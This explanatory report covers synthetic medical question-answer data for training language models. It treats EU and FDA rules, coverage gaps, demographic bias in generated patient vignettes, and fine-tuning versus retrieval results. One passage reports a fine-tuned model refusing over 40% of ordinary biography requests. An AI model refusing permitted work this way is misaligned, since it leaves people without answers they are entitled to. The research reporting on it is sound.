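Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. Developers must manage this data and examine its origin, preparation, possible biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The article doesn't set a maximum error rate or a number of examples to review.

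These duties do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as the triage of emergency patients. They start on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, including those on medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July 2026.

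The delay was partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that explain how to comply. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Article 10 has no separate quality standard for synthetic data, so generated pairs must meet the same requirements as any others. Under Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), the developer of a high-risk system may use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to find and correct bias only if using other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be effective. Synthetic data may often be ineffective for this because, as Nazar warns, it can carry over biases from the data it was modeled on.

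The Act also exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Many datasets in this field come from research projects. A company that used one to build a high-risk medical product would have to account for the data's origin itself, which would be hard if the researchers had kept no records.

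The US FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected and labeled their data, how they kept test data separate from training data, and how well the data represents the patients who will use the device. The guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that followed it would, in practice, have to disclose any use of data written by a language model.

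Legal governance and benchmarking standards for synthetic health data remain unclear, according to Yalic in *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, a September 2025 white paper from the healthcare task force of the European data association BDVA. Yalic calls for shared benchmarks for assessing the data.

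## What do the generated pairs leave out?

A dataset can lack answers that patients need even if every pair in it is correct. Expert review rarely reveals this, because reviewers read only the pairs in the dataset. To find what is missing, a developer has to compare the pairs with the source documents or with the questions that people really ask.

### Coverage of the source and coverage of need

Source coverage is the share of the source material that has at least one pair:

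source coverage = sections with at least one pair / all sections

Need coverage is the share of real questions that the pairs answer:

need coverage = real questions that at least one pair answers / all real questions

Suppose a guideline for doctors has 20 sections on metformin, and a generator has written pairs for 18 of them, so source coverage is 90%. A clinic then logs 200 questions from patients who take the drug.

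| Subject of the question | Questions asked | Questions that a pair answers |
|---|---|---|
| Upset stomach and other side effects | 70 | 10 |
| Missed doses | 45 | 0 |
| Alcohol, food and other medicines | 40 | 5 |
| Weight | 25 | 0 |
| Kidney function and blood tests | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | 30 |

Need coverage is only 15%. More pairs from the same guideline could raise source coverage to 100%, but they would hardly change need coverage, because the guideline is about when to prescribe metformin and most of the patients want to know how to live with it.

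The formula for need coverage counts every question equally, so a dataset could score 99% and still have no answer for someone thinking about suicide. A developer can correct for this by giving each question i a weight wᵢ based on the harm a bad answer could do. Need coverage is then Σwᵢcᵢ / Σwᵢ, where cᵢ is 1 if a pair answers question i and 0 otherwise.

### How developers measure the gaps

A developer who has recorded which section each pair came from can easily calculate how much of the source the pairs cover. If there is no source, someone has to list the important concepts before checking for gaps. Zouakia and colleagues describe a study in which 13 models wrote questions about the tissues of the urinary system, and all 13 omitted key concepts or asked about some of them too often. Such omissions may be common in teaching material, since 82% of the studies in their review gave the model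 a prompt but no source.

Researchers estimate need coverage by labeling each question by subject, severity, setting and kind of patient, then comparing the proportions with those in real life. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) did this for 18,707 consumer health questions from six public test sets, with 16 labels per question. Managing a chronic disease made up 5.5% of the questions, while chronic conditions account for 39% of doctor's office visits in the comparison data. Preventive care made up 2.7% of the questions, lab results appeared in 5.2%, and self-harm and suicidal thoughts made up less than 0.7%.

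Office visits are an imperfect measure of what people ask chatbots. A person with diabetes may see a doctor every three months and ask a chatbot only about a new rash. Logs of chatbot questions would be a better comparison, but companies rarely publish them, and the logs contain private health information.

Labels for subject and severity also miss differences in how people ask. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that patients often ask short questions in everyday words and leave out facts that a doctor would have to ask for. Exam questions are long, use technical terms and include everything needed to reach one right answer. Many generated pairs resemble exam questions because developers ask for that format. Even among the public questions in the Fully Open Meditron corpus, only about 6% come from consumers.

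Real questions can also rest on a false belief. A patient might ask, "My kidneys are getting weaker, so how much more metformin should I take?" A generator that writes questions to fit a passage is unlikely to produce this one, because the passage doesn't contain the false belief. For this reason, *MedRedFlag* (2026) argues that a good score on model-written patient questions is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

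Finally, developers look for near-duplicates, since a thousand versions of one question add little coverage. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Can I start metformin with an eGFR of 38?" and "Is metformin safe to begin if kidney function is 38?" share two of 16 words, for a similarity of 0.13, although they mean the same thing. Changing 38 to 58 in the first question produces a version with a similarity of 0.80 to the original, although the answer is different. Word overlap therefore detects copied wording much better than repeated content.

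### How Fully Open Meditron's proportions changed

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues generated vignettes to fill gaps in public medical data, including emergencies, children, older patients and places with few resources. Emergency care made up 15.0% of the source vignettes and 38.7% of the generated ones, and life-threatening cases made up 8.6% and 31.8%.

These percentages describe changes to the vignettes, not to the whole corpus. The vignettes are 4% of the corpus's items but about 15% of its text, because they are longer than most items. The paper's introduction also applies the starting figures to the public question sets, but its detailed comparison puts life-threatening cases in those sets at 2.2%.

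The exam-style pairs are a much larger part of the corpus, and their proportions changed more. The last column of the table combines the public questions with the generated ones because the models trained on both.

| Label | Public questions | Generated exam-style pairs | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 3.7% | 32.7% | 18.3% |
| Pulmonology (lungs) | 2.9% | 32.2% | 17.7% |
| Adult patients | 35.8% | 84.6% | 60.4% |
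| Routine cases | 45.6% | 11.7% | 28.5% |
| Urgent cases | 28.0% | 67.8% | 48.1% |
| Life-threatening cases | 2.2% | 16.3% | 9.3% |

The paper describes this as broader coverage that promotes under-represented specialties. That is true of heart and lung medicine, but if each pair has one specialty, all other specialties together fell from 93% of the public questions to 35% of the generated ones. Coverage of adults also rose, even though the project had identified children and older people as gaps. Part of that rise may come from vignettes that state an age where a short exam question gave none.

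The prompt probably explains much of the change. It specified a realistic case with a clear timeline but no quota for specialty or age. Each request was separate, so the generator had no record of the cases it had already written. If an adult with chest pain is the most likely case on the first request, it will be about as likely on the hundred-thousandth.

The guideline pairs changed far less. Routine cases went from 42.4% to 48.2%, and urgent ones from 39.5% to 41.7%. To compare whole sets of labels, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

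½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of label i in the two sets, and mᵢ is their average. The result is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for sets with no labels in common. For the guideline pairs it was at most 0.014. The vignettes' change in emergency care works out to about 0.05 when each vignette is counted only as emergency or not. The guideline pairs probably stayed closer because every request contained a different guideline, which largely determined the subject.

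A language model, Qwen3-32B, assigned all the labels for both the source and the generated material, so the researchers reason that its mistakes largely cancel out. They cancel only if the model makes the same mistakes on both. Suppose 20% of cases in each set are emergencies, and the model misses 30% of them in short exam questions but 10% in detailed vignettes. The labels would then show a rise from 14% to 18% even though the true share was the same. An error of that size couldn't explain a ninefold rise in cardiology, but it could account for some of the smaller differences. Doctors could check for it by labeling a few hundred cases from each set.

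### Stereotyped patients

If a developer doesn't specify who the patient is, the generator tends to produce the same kind of person repeatedly. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, asked GPT-4 for 1,000 patient descriptions for each of 18 conditions and compared them with US data. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 97% of the patients were Black and 81% were Black women. Both groups do have a higher risk of the disease, but GPT-4 greatly overrepresented them. Of the rheumatoid arthritis patients whose gender was given, 97% were female.

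Two later models that work through a problem before answering did no better. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They counted a condition as misrepresented if the share of at least one racial group was more than 20 percentage points off. By that standard, GPT-4 had misrepresented 12 of the 18 conditions, while o3-mini misrepresented 14 and DeepSeek-R1 misrepresented 16. Both newer models date from early 2025, so models released since then may behave differently.

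A check for near-duplicates would not have found the problem, because the wording varied even though the patients were so alike. Fewer than 0.1% of the comparisons between vignettes had a word similarity above 0.8.

The researchers also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 vignettes. It often mentioned that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without using any numbers. This suggests that the model describes a typical patient each time. If 60% of people with a disease are women, the typical patient is a woman, so 1,000 descriptions of a typical patient will all describe women. Describing a typical patient is reasonable when the request is for one case, but it becomes a problem when a developer treats a thousand such answers as a sample of the population.

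In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each write 15,000 cases covering 15 heart and blood-vessel conditions. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of the conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. Men made up 90% of its heart failure patients, compared with about half of real patients. GPT-4o over-represented men in 11 conditions and women in the other four. If Fully Open Meditron's generator has the same bias, its roughly 70,000 exam-style cardiology pairs describe mostly men.

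The direction of the bias depends on the model. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared 8,289 cases from three Chinese models with national data.

| Group of patients | National data | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minorities, among hypertension patients | 10.3% | 20.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Low education, among diabetes patients | 45.5% | 14.9% | 84.1% | 27.0% |
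| High education, among hepatitis B patients | 22.2% | 92.4% | 38.4% | 85.2% |

In an equal mix of the three models' diabetes cases, 42% of patients would have low education, which is close to the national figure, although no single model's cases came near it. Mixing wouldn't help much for hepatitis B, because all three models erred in the same direction.

The problem also affects smaller open models and other kinds of text. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found that OLMo's vignettes of sarcoidosis and multiple sclerosis included too many women. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* examined synthetic health records that seven models generated for 20 diseases. Five of the models got the sex ratio significantly wrong for 17 or 18 of the diseases. The other two showed less bias mainly because so many of their records were invalid.

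### Missing languages and places

Onyame and colleagues list 11 existing medical datasets. Five cover a single language, and only one includes a language with few written resources. Their own dataset includes five such languages. A generator may also write less well in some languages than in others. In Zouakia and colleagues' study, the Turkish cases drew praise for their wording, but the Japanese cases sometimes had wrong terms, faulty grammar or stray words from other languages.

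A dataset can include a language but leave out medical practice in the places where people speak it. Onyame and colleagues' questions come from a US government website, so a question in Hausa may still depend on tests and drugs that a clinic in northern Nigeria doesn't have. Questions from US guidelines, such as the 222 in *Verifiable by Construction*, may have the same problem.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues included 18,275 questions from AfriMed-QA, a collection from across Africa, to reduce the North American and European slant of their data. These questions make up about 8% of the public ones. The paper doesn't report how much the share of low-resource settings changed after generation, so it is hard to tell whether they became better represented.

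Few researchers are looking for these gaps. Of the 72 studies in Zouakia and colleagues' review, only four compared the generated patients with real populations or otherwise analyzed bias in detail. Three of the 72 involved an African country, and one was from South America.

### Remedies and their limits

A developer can cover every section of a source by requesting at least one pair for each. If each pair instead comes from a random section, n pairs are expected to cover a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/s)ⁿ of a guideline with s sections. With 40 sections, 40 random pairs would cover 64% on average, and reaching 95% would take about 120 pairs, while one pair per section covers all of them with 40. Fully Open Meditron generates a fixed ten questions per guideline, which can cover at most a quarter of a guideline with 40 sections.

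*From Guidelines to Guarantees* (2025) turns a guideline into a graph, a network of linked facts, and generates questions from the links. A developer can then list which links have a question and regenerate the set when the guideline changes. But even a set that covers the whole guideline can't supply an answer that the guideline lacks, so the patients with missed doses would still get no help.

**Setting quotas.** Asking the generator to be fair is unreliable. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common a disease was in each group, the proportions barely changed. When they told it to avoid bias, it over-represented women and Black patients for every disease. A more reliable method is to have an ordinary program choose the patient's age, sex and condition and put them in the prompt. The question generator in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025)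 lets developers set disorders, symptoms and patient characteristics in this way. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) likewise draws invented patients from documented distributions, although it advises against training clinical decision-support models on the results.

Quotas control only what the developer lists. A quota for emergencies alone could be filled entirely with heart attacks in adults. But the number of combinations grows quickly as the developer lists more attributes. Twenty specialties, four age groups, two sexes, three levels of severity and three settings give 1,440 combinations, or 72,000 pairs at 50 pairs each.

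The developer also has to decide which proportions to use. Matching the real population works for common conditions, but it leaves very few examples of rare emergencies. A test for bias needs equal groups. Sometimes the real proportions are unknown. Liu and colleagues couldn't check the income of hepatitis B patients because they had no nationally representative figures.

A quota can also change the patients' demographics without changing the clinical details. For example, a program can make half the heart attack patients women, but if the generator gives those women the textbook symptoms of men, a model trained on the pairs will learn little about how heart attacks differ in women.

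Starting from real questions, taken from clinics, forums or search engines, is the most direct way to raise need coverage. Fully Open Meditron's generator received five existing questions as examples, but the specialties its own questions covered still drifted far from those of the existing questions. Keeping each real question unchanged and generating only the answer avoids that drift and preserves everyday wording and mistaken beliefs. The developer then has to find a source for each answer, because a generator without one will rely on what it learned in training.

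Real questions also have gaps. They come from people who have internet access, write in a language the service supports, and feel able to ask. Someone having a stroke is unlikely to type a question. Questions about a rare disease can also be too few to show up in a sample of a log, and that gap can widen if developers train later models on the output of earlier ones.

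## Does training on generated pairs improve a model?

Most published experiments have found that training on generated pairs improves a model, at least on the tests the developers chose. The fairest comparison is between a fine-tuned model and the same model before fine-tuning, called the base model, because a comparison with any other model also reflects every other difference between the two.

In *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained GatorTronGPT partly on 82 billion words of real patient records, then had it write 20 billion words of invented clinical notes. Models trained on 5 to 20 billion of the invented words matched or slightly beat one trained on about 90 billion words of mostly real notes. The team attributed this to heavy repetition in the real notes and the wider vocabulary of the invented ones,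 which had more than eight times as many distinct words. The invented notes were free text, not question-and-answer pairs, and GatorTronGPT could write them only because it had learned from real records.

### Fully Open Meditron's results

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned six models on their corpus, and all six improved. The table gives each model's average score out of 100 on five tests. Four are multiple-choice, and the fifth is HealthBench, in which a judge model scores free-text answers against checklists written by physicians. The last column gives scores on MedXpertQA, the only multiple-choice test drawn from a collection that did not also supply training data.

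| Model and billions of parameters | Base | Fine-tuned | Gain | Gain on MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM, 9 | 31.9 | 42.7 | +10.7 | +1.3 |
| Apertus, 8 | 35.6 | 48.4 | +12.8 | +2.0 |
| Apertus, 70 | 47.2 | 53.8 | +6.6 | +4.6 |
| OLMo 2, 32 | 48.3 | 53.2 | +4.9 | +4.9 |
| EuroLLM, 22 | 50.7 | 51.4 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 | 57.5 | 58.6 | +1.1 | +1.3 |

(For OLMo 2, the paper prints a base average of 51.5 and a gain of 1.65, but the five base scores it lists average 48.3.)

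The two smallest models gained the most, but more than half of Apertus 8B's gain came from one test, PubMedQA, where the answer is yes, no or maybe. Its score on that test rose from 37.6% to 75.6%, which added 7.6 points to its average. Random guessing would score about 33%, and the larger Apertus scored 66.8% before any medical fine-tuning. Apertus 8B may have learned how to answer this kind of question more than it learned medicine. PubMedQA also accounted for about half of EuroLLM 9B's gain.

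The researchers consider gains above 2.5 points robust, so the gains for EuroLLM 22B and Gemma 3 could be due to chance. On MedXpertQA, only the gains for Apertus 70B and OLMo 2 clearly exceed the sampling error.

Fine-tuning also weakened the general abilities of some of the models. Apertus 70B's average on three non-medical tests fell from 54.1 to 40.7, mostly because it got worse at following explicit instructions. Gemma 3's score for following instructions fell from 76.3 to 53.4, while OLMo 2's barely changed.

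### Training for a narrower job

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the roughly 10,000 questions they had computed from guidelines. None of the training data came from their four tests. They also tried other ways of using guidelines with the same model.

| How Qwen3.5-9B used the guidelines | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not at all (base model) | 53.3% |
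| Looked up passages for each question | 54.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the raw text | 48.5% |
| Trained on the generated pairs | 58.8% |

Fine-tuning on the raw text made the model worse, although the text came from the same guidelines as the question-answer pairs. With the raw text, the model was trained to write more guideline text rather than to apply a guideline to a patient, as it was with the pairs. This is good evidence that turning a document into questions and answers can be worth the effort.

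Training raised the model's score by 8.7 percentage points on published case reports and 6.9 on US exam questions, but only 3 to 4 on two tests that used real hospital records. Across all 4,170 test questions, it corrected 325 of the base model's wrong answers and made 93 of its right answers wrong. The gains on case reports and exams may be slightly overstated, because the team used validation scores on those two tests to choose the final version of the model. Some of the improvement came from a second training stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and received a reward when they matched the output of the guideline program.

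Woo and colleagues trained models for one task, finding facts in hospital notes. One of their tests had 23 questions based on the entry criteria for a trial of apixaban, and people labeled the right answers for 100 notes. Fine-tuning on pairs written by a 70-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 84.0% to 93.5%. The larger model scored 88.7%.

A third of the small model's gain came from one question, about blood glucose, on which its accuracy rose from 25.0% to 98.5%. The base model could find most of the other lab values, so fine-tuning probably corrected a misunderstanding of the question or how to answer it rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

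The fine-tuned small model did worse than its generator, but better than its base model, on an older set of trial-matching questions with notes from a different hospital system. When the team left either the unanswerable questions or the supporting quotations and explanations out of the training data, the fine-tuned model did worse than its base on this set. The small model is still much cheaper to run. The team estimated that answering the 23 questions for 10,000 patients would cost $929 with the small model and $4,066 with the large one.

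### Which pairs helped?

Developers run an ablation to find out which part of a training set matters. They remove one part, retrain the model from the same starting point, and compare the results. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues did this with Apertus 70B. The last column of the table shows how often a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the base model's, with a tie counting as half.

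| Removed from the corpus | Average of five tests | Four multiple-choice tests | HealthBench | Preferred to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.77 | 54.25 | 51.86 | 79.6% |
| Public question sets | 49.74 | 52.12 | 40.22 | 73.4% |
| Generated exam-style questions | 52.69 | 52.87 | 51.95 | 78.7% |
| Generated guideline questions | 54.34 | 54.88 | 52.22 | 78.7% |
| Generated vignettes | 53.69 | 54.27 | 51.39 | 75.5% |
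| Everything (base model) | 47.18 | 48.05 | 43.72 | n/a |

Removing the public question sets lowered the average score by far the most. People wrote most of these questions and their official answers, although the generator wrote the explanations. Over half of the fall came from HealthBench, where the model trained without them scored lower than the base model. The paper concludes that exam-style training also improves free-text answers. This may be true, but the public sets include about 14,000 questions from ordinary people, which resemble HealthBench much more than exam questions do. The ablation removed both kinds together, so it can't separate their effects.

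Removing the three generated parts one at a time changed the average by −1.08, +0.57 and −0.08 points. These effects probably aren't additive, because the generated exam questions imitate the public ones, and either set can partly make up for the loss of the other. If they were additive, the generated questions would account for about 0.6 of the 6.6 points that Apertus gained. The paper doesn't report results for a model trained on the public questions alone, which would show how much the generated questions contributed. The generated vignettes seemed to help with free-text answers, though they were only 4% of the items.

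The guideline questions are the only generated part of this corpus in which each pair is based on a source document. The average was 0.57 points higher without them, a difference too small to show that they did harm. But there is no sign that they helped, so the result does not support the expectation that grounding produces a better model.

Several things may explain this. The guideline questions make up only about 8% of the corpus's text. The exams mostly test settled knowledge, much of which was probably in the base model's original training data. None of the five tests was designed to check whether a model follows the guidelines in the corpus. A developer could measure that by asking about recommendations that have changed recently, which a model relying on older knowledge would get wrong.

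Removing the guideline questions also cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, from 32.8 to 12.8. Those questions may have helped the model keep answering multiple-choice questions in the expected format, since medical guidelines are unlikely to have taught it physics or law.

Even if grounding adds nothing to a test score, it still makes pairs easier to check and update.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

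A multiple-choice question supplies the possible answers, so a model doesn't have to produce an exception, identify a missing fact, or judge how urgent a problem is. If the question is whether to start metformin at an eGFR of 38, a model that chooses "not recommended" is scored as correct, even if its written answer to a patient would have included a dangerous dose of another drug.

Two further experiments by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues show how far a model's exam scores can diverge from the quality of its free-text answers. In the first, they replaced their generator, GPT-OSS-120B, with Qwen3-30B. In the second, they kept the original generator and made general instruction data 10% of the training mixture, to restore the model's ability to follow instructions. The HealthBench scores below are lower than those above because a smaller judge model assigned them.

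| Training data for Apertus 70B | Four multiple-choice tests | HealthBench | Preferred to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 48.1 | 32.3 | n/a |
| Original corpus | 54.3 | 40.1 | 79.6% |
| Pairs from Qwen3-30B | 56.2 | 14.4 | 41.7% |
| Corpus plus general data | 54.2 | 32.6 | 57.7% |

A developer who looked only at the exam scores would have switched to Qwen3-30B and ended up with a model whose free-text answers were worse than before any fine-tuning. Adding general data restored most of the model's ability to follow instructions. The paper says the medical gains were largely preserved, which is true of the exam scores, but the gain on HealthBench almost disappeared.

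These free-text results depend on judge models, which also have weaknesses. Shen and colleagues instead asked two physicians to compare explanations by the fine-tuned Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-5.0 for 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. The physicians didn't know which model had written which explanation. They preferred the fine-tuned model's explanation in 93 judgments and GPT-5.0's in 28, with 39 ties. The biggest difference was in completeness. The paper also prints complete answers to three other cases, all of which GPT-5.0 got wrong. In the first, GPT-5.0's explanation is much shorter than the fine-tuned model's. If the same was true of the 30 cases, length may account for part of the preference. GPT-5.0 still had the higher average accuracy on the four tests, at 65.3%.

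### Do medical models beat general ones?

Before these results, there was good reason to doubt that medical fine-tuning was worthwhile at all. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models*, compared medical models with general ones on case challenges from two medical journals and on clinical tasks such as summarizing documents and assigning diagnosis codes. They chose tests that were unlikely to be in the medical models' training data, and the medical models mostly did worse. An overlapping team, Dada, Koraş and colleagues, in *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, compared 12 medical models with their base models on six clinical tasks and found that 11 had got worse.

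Both studies tested medical training in general, not generated pairs, but their criticism also applies to generated pairs. A model can improve on exams that resemble its training data while getting worse at the work a hospital needs.

Newer results counter part of this criticism. Woo and colleagues' small model beat its base model on real notes with human-labeled answers. Shen and colleagues' model beat its base model on four tests it had not been trained for, two of them built from hospital records. Each team trained its model for a fairly specific skill.

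The case for broad medical fine-tuning is weaker. Fully Open Meditron's gains on the unseen exam were mostly small, and its tests did not include summarizing records or assigning codes. Those tasks depend on following instructions, an ability that several of its models partly lost. In the same paper, an earlier medical version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.6 points lower than its base model on the medical tests, and its average on general tests fell from 71.0 to 45.6.

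Newer general models can also quickly overtake a medical model. Shen and colleagues tested 11 open medical models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the untuned Qwen3.5-9B had a higher average score than any of them. Llama-Aloe-Beta-8B, from Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' project, averaged 48.9%, and MedAlpaca averaged 25.8%. Most of the 11 started from older base models, so their lower scores don't show that their medical training failed, but a hospital using one of them could have done better by switching to a newer general model.

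Fully Open Meditron's gains also tended to shrink as the base model got stronger. None of these experiments fine-tuned a model close to the best now available, and such a model may gain less than an 8-billion-parameter one.

### Fine-tuning or looking it up

The main alternative to fine-tuning is retrieval. A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. Fine-tuning changes p(y | x), the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and adds the passages d to its input, so the probability becomes p(y | d, x).

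Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025), in *ECG-LLM*, compared the two methods on electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity. Llama 3.3 70B wrote pairs from the specialist literature. The team fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3.1 on the pairs and separately gave the untuned models access to the same literature through retrieval. These are the results for 534 generated multiple-choice questions that an expert had checked:

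| Model | Base | Retrieval | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 85.0% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.5% | 86.5% | 88.2% |

Fine-tuning and retrieval both improved the models' scores, and models using either method beat Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 81.7%. A cardiologist then wrote 40 questions that were more complex and graded the answers. On these, the fine-tuned models did slightly worse than their base models and gave more answers that were completely wrong, while the models with retrieval ranked equally with Claude. The paper ranks the fine-tuned 70B model first overall, but three of its four kinds of test used material generated from the same literature as the training pairs. The cardiologist's questions are closer to real use, though there were only 40 of them and only one person graded the answers.

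Retrieval did much less for Shen and colleagues' model, raising its average by 0.8 points. Their retrieval method was fairly weak. It matched words instead of meanings, and it cut each of the three passages it found to 700 characters (a little over 100 words), although a passage could have thousands. The passage that mattered may often have been missing. Also, most of the test questions asked for a diagnosis, which a treatment guideline wouldn't help much with.

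Generated pairs can also be useful for retrieval. Zheng and colleagues had models look up pairs from *MIRIAD* while answering questions from Indian medical entrance exams, without fine-tuning the models on the pairs. They compared this with looking up the original passages. The table shows the results with the better of their two search models.

| Model | No retrieval | Original passages | Generated pairs |
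|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.5% | 55.9% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1% | 55.9% | 59.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.8% | 74.6% | 77.2% |

Scores were 1.2% to 6.7% higher with the pairs than with the passages in all six comparisons across the two search models. One likely reason is that the pairs are shorter. The team allowed 1,000 tokens of retrieved text per question, enough for about one full passage or eight pairs, and eight pairs can come from several papers. The pairs' advantage over no retrieval was much less consistent. Claude's score rose 0.4 points with one search model and fell 0.4 with the other, perhaps because Claude had already learned most of what the pairs contained.

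The pairs also helped Llama 3.1 8B spot false medical answers, but less than the paper's main figure suggests. The paper emphasizes a 22.5-point rise in F1, a score that falls sharply when a model misses many of the false answers. The model's overall accuracy rose only from 63.5% to 66.6%.

These comparisons favor fine-tuning for skills and formats, such as extracting a lab value or recognizing that a note doesn't contain one. A small fine-tuned model can also run inside a hospital at low cost. Retrieval is better suited to facts that change. When the metformin label changed in 2016, a developer using retrieval could have replaced one document, and the next answer could have drawn on the new one. A model fine-tuned on the old creatinine limits would have kept using them until someone corrected the pairs and trained it again. The training itself is quick (Apertus 70B took less than seven hours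 on 32 graphics processors), but finding every affected pair and testing the new model would take much longer.

Retrieval can also fail, either because the search returns the wrong passage or because the model answers from what it learned in training instead of using the right one. Retrieved passages also make the prompt longer, which makes every answer more expensive.

Developers can combine fine-tuning with supplying the source text in the prompt, as Woo and colleagues did in a sense. Their model always had the patient's note in its prompt, so the facts came from the note, and fine-tuning taught the model how to read it. A developer could do the same with guidelines by training a model on pairs that include the guideline passage, then supplying the current version with each question.

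## What do wrong or one-sided pairs do to a model?

Training on generated pairs can raise a model's exam scores and still damage it in ways that exams don't detect. The share of bad data needed to cause damage ranges from 0.001% of the text to most of the dataset, depending on what is wrong with the data, and some harm comes even from true pairs.

### True facts that are new to the model

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the answer in a training pair, whether or not the model had already learned that fact. Researchers long suspected that training on unknown facts teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2, a Google model that is now obsolete. They asked it each question 170 times with varied prompts and settings, and classed a fact as unknown if it never gave the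 right answer. Then they fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and the unknown facts did little harm until the model had learned them. It then began to miss questions it could answer before. The most extreme case was a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts. On test questions that the original model had reliably answered, it scored 95.6% when the team stopped training early and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. A model trained just as long on reliably known facts scored 98.4%.

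A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

In the formula, k is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and u is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned to answer. If half the pairs are known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned them all. Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage.

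Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in newer models. They trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it knew beforehand peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy did not fall this way when the training set contained only known facts.

To find the cause, the team taught the model invented facts about either realistic names, such as a city called Bergadena, or random codes. Facts about the invented cities made it give wrong answers about real ones, such as Milan, but even a million facts about codes did almost no harm. If the model were simply learning to answer regardless of what it knew, the facts about codes should have done damage too. New facts therefore seem to interfere with similar old ones. Drug names are often alike (many beta-blockers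 end in "-olol"), so medical data may be especially prone to this, although the team didn't test it.

Their remedy, self-distillation, adds a penalty to the training loss when the model's outputs drift from those of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the 15-point fall to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On 15,000 pairs from Alpaca, the generated collection that ChatDoctor's developers used, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation. Compared with the model before any fine-tuning, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points, so everyday generated data did fairly little harm in this test. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few known facts late in training also helps.

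Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied longer answers in *Stick to What You Know*. They split the training responses into single claims and tested which ones a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could recall. They trained three versions of the model with different shares of claims it could recall and asked each version for 500 short biographies.

| Known claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
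|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Training only on known claims made the answers more accurate, but the model refused over 40% of requests and gave fewer correct facts in total. A training set with half unknown claims lowered accuracy about as much as one with only unknown claims. All three sets contained the same 302 examples of refusals, but only the set with all known claims led to frequent refusals.

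Developers usually generate pairs with a stronger model than the one they are training, so many of the pairs will contain facts that are new to the model being trained. This is another reason to supply changing or obscure facts through retrieval.

### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

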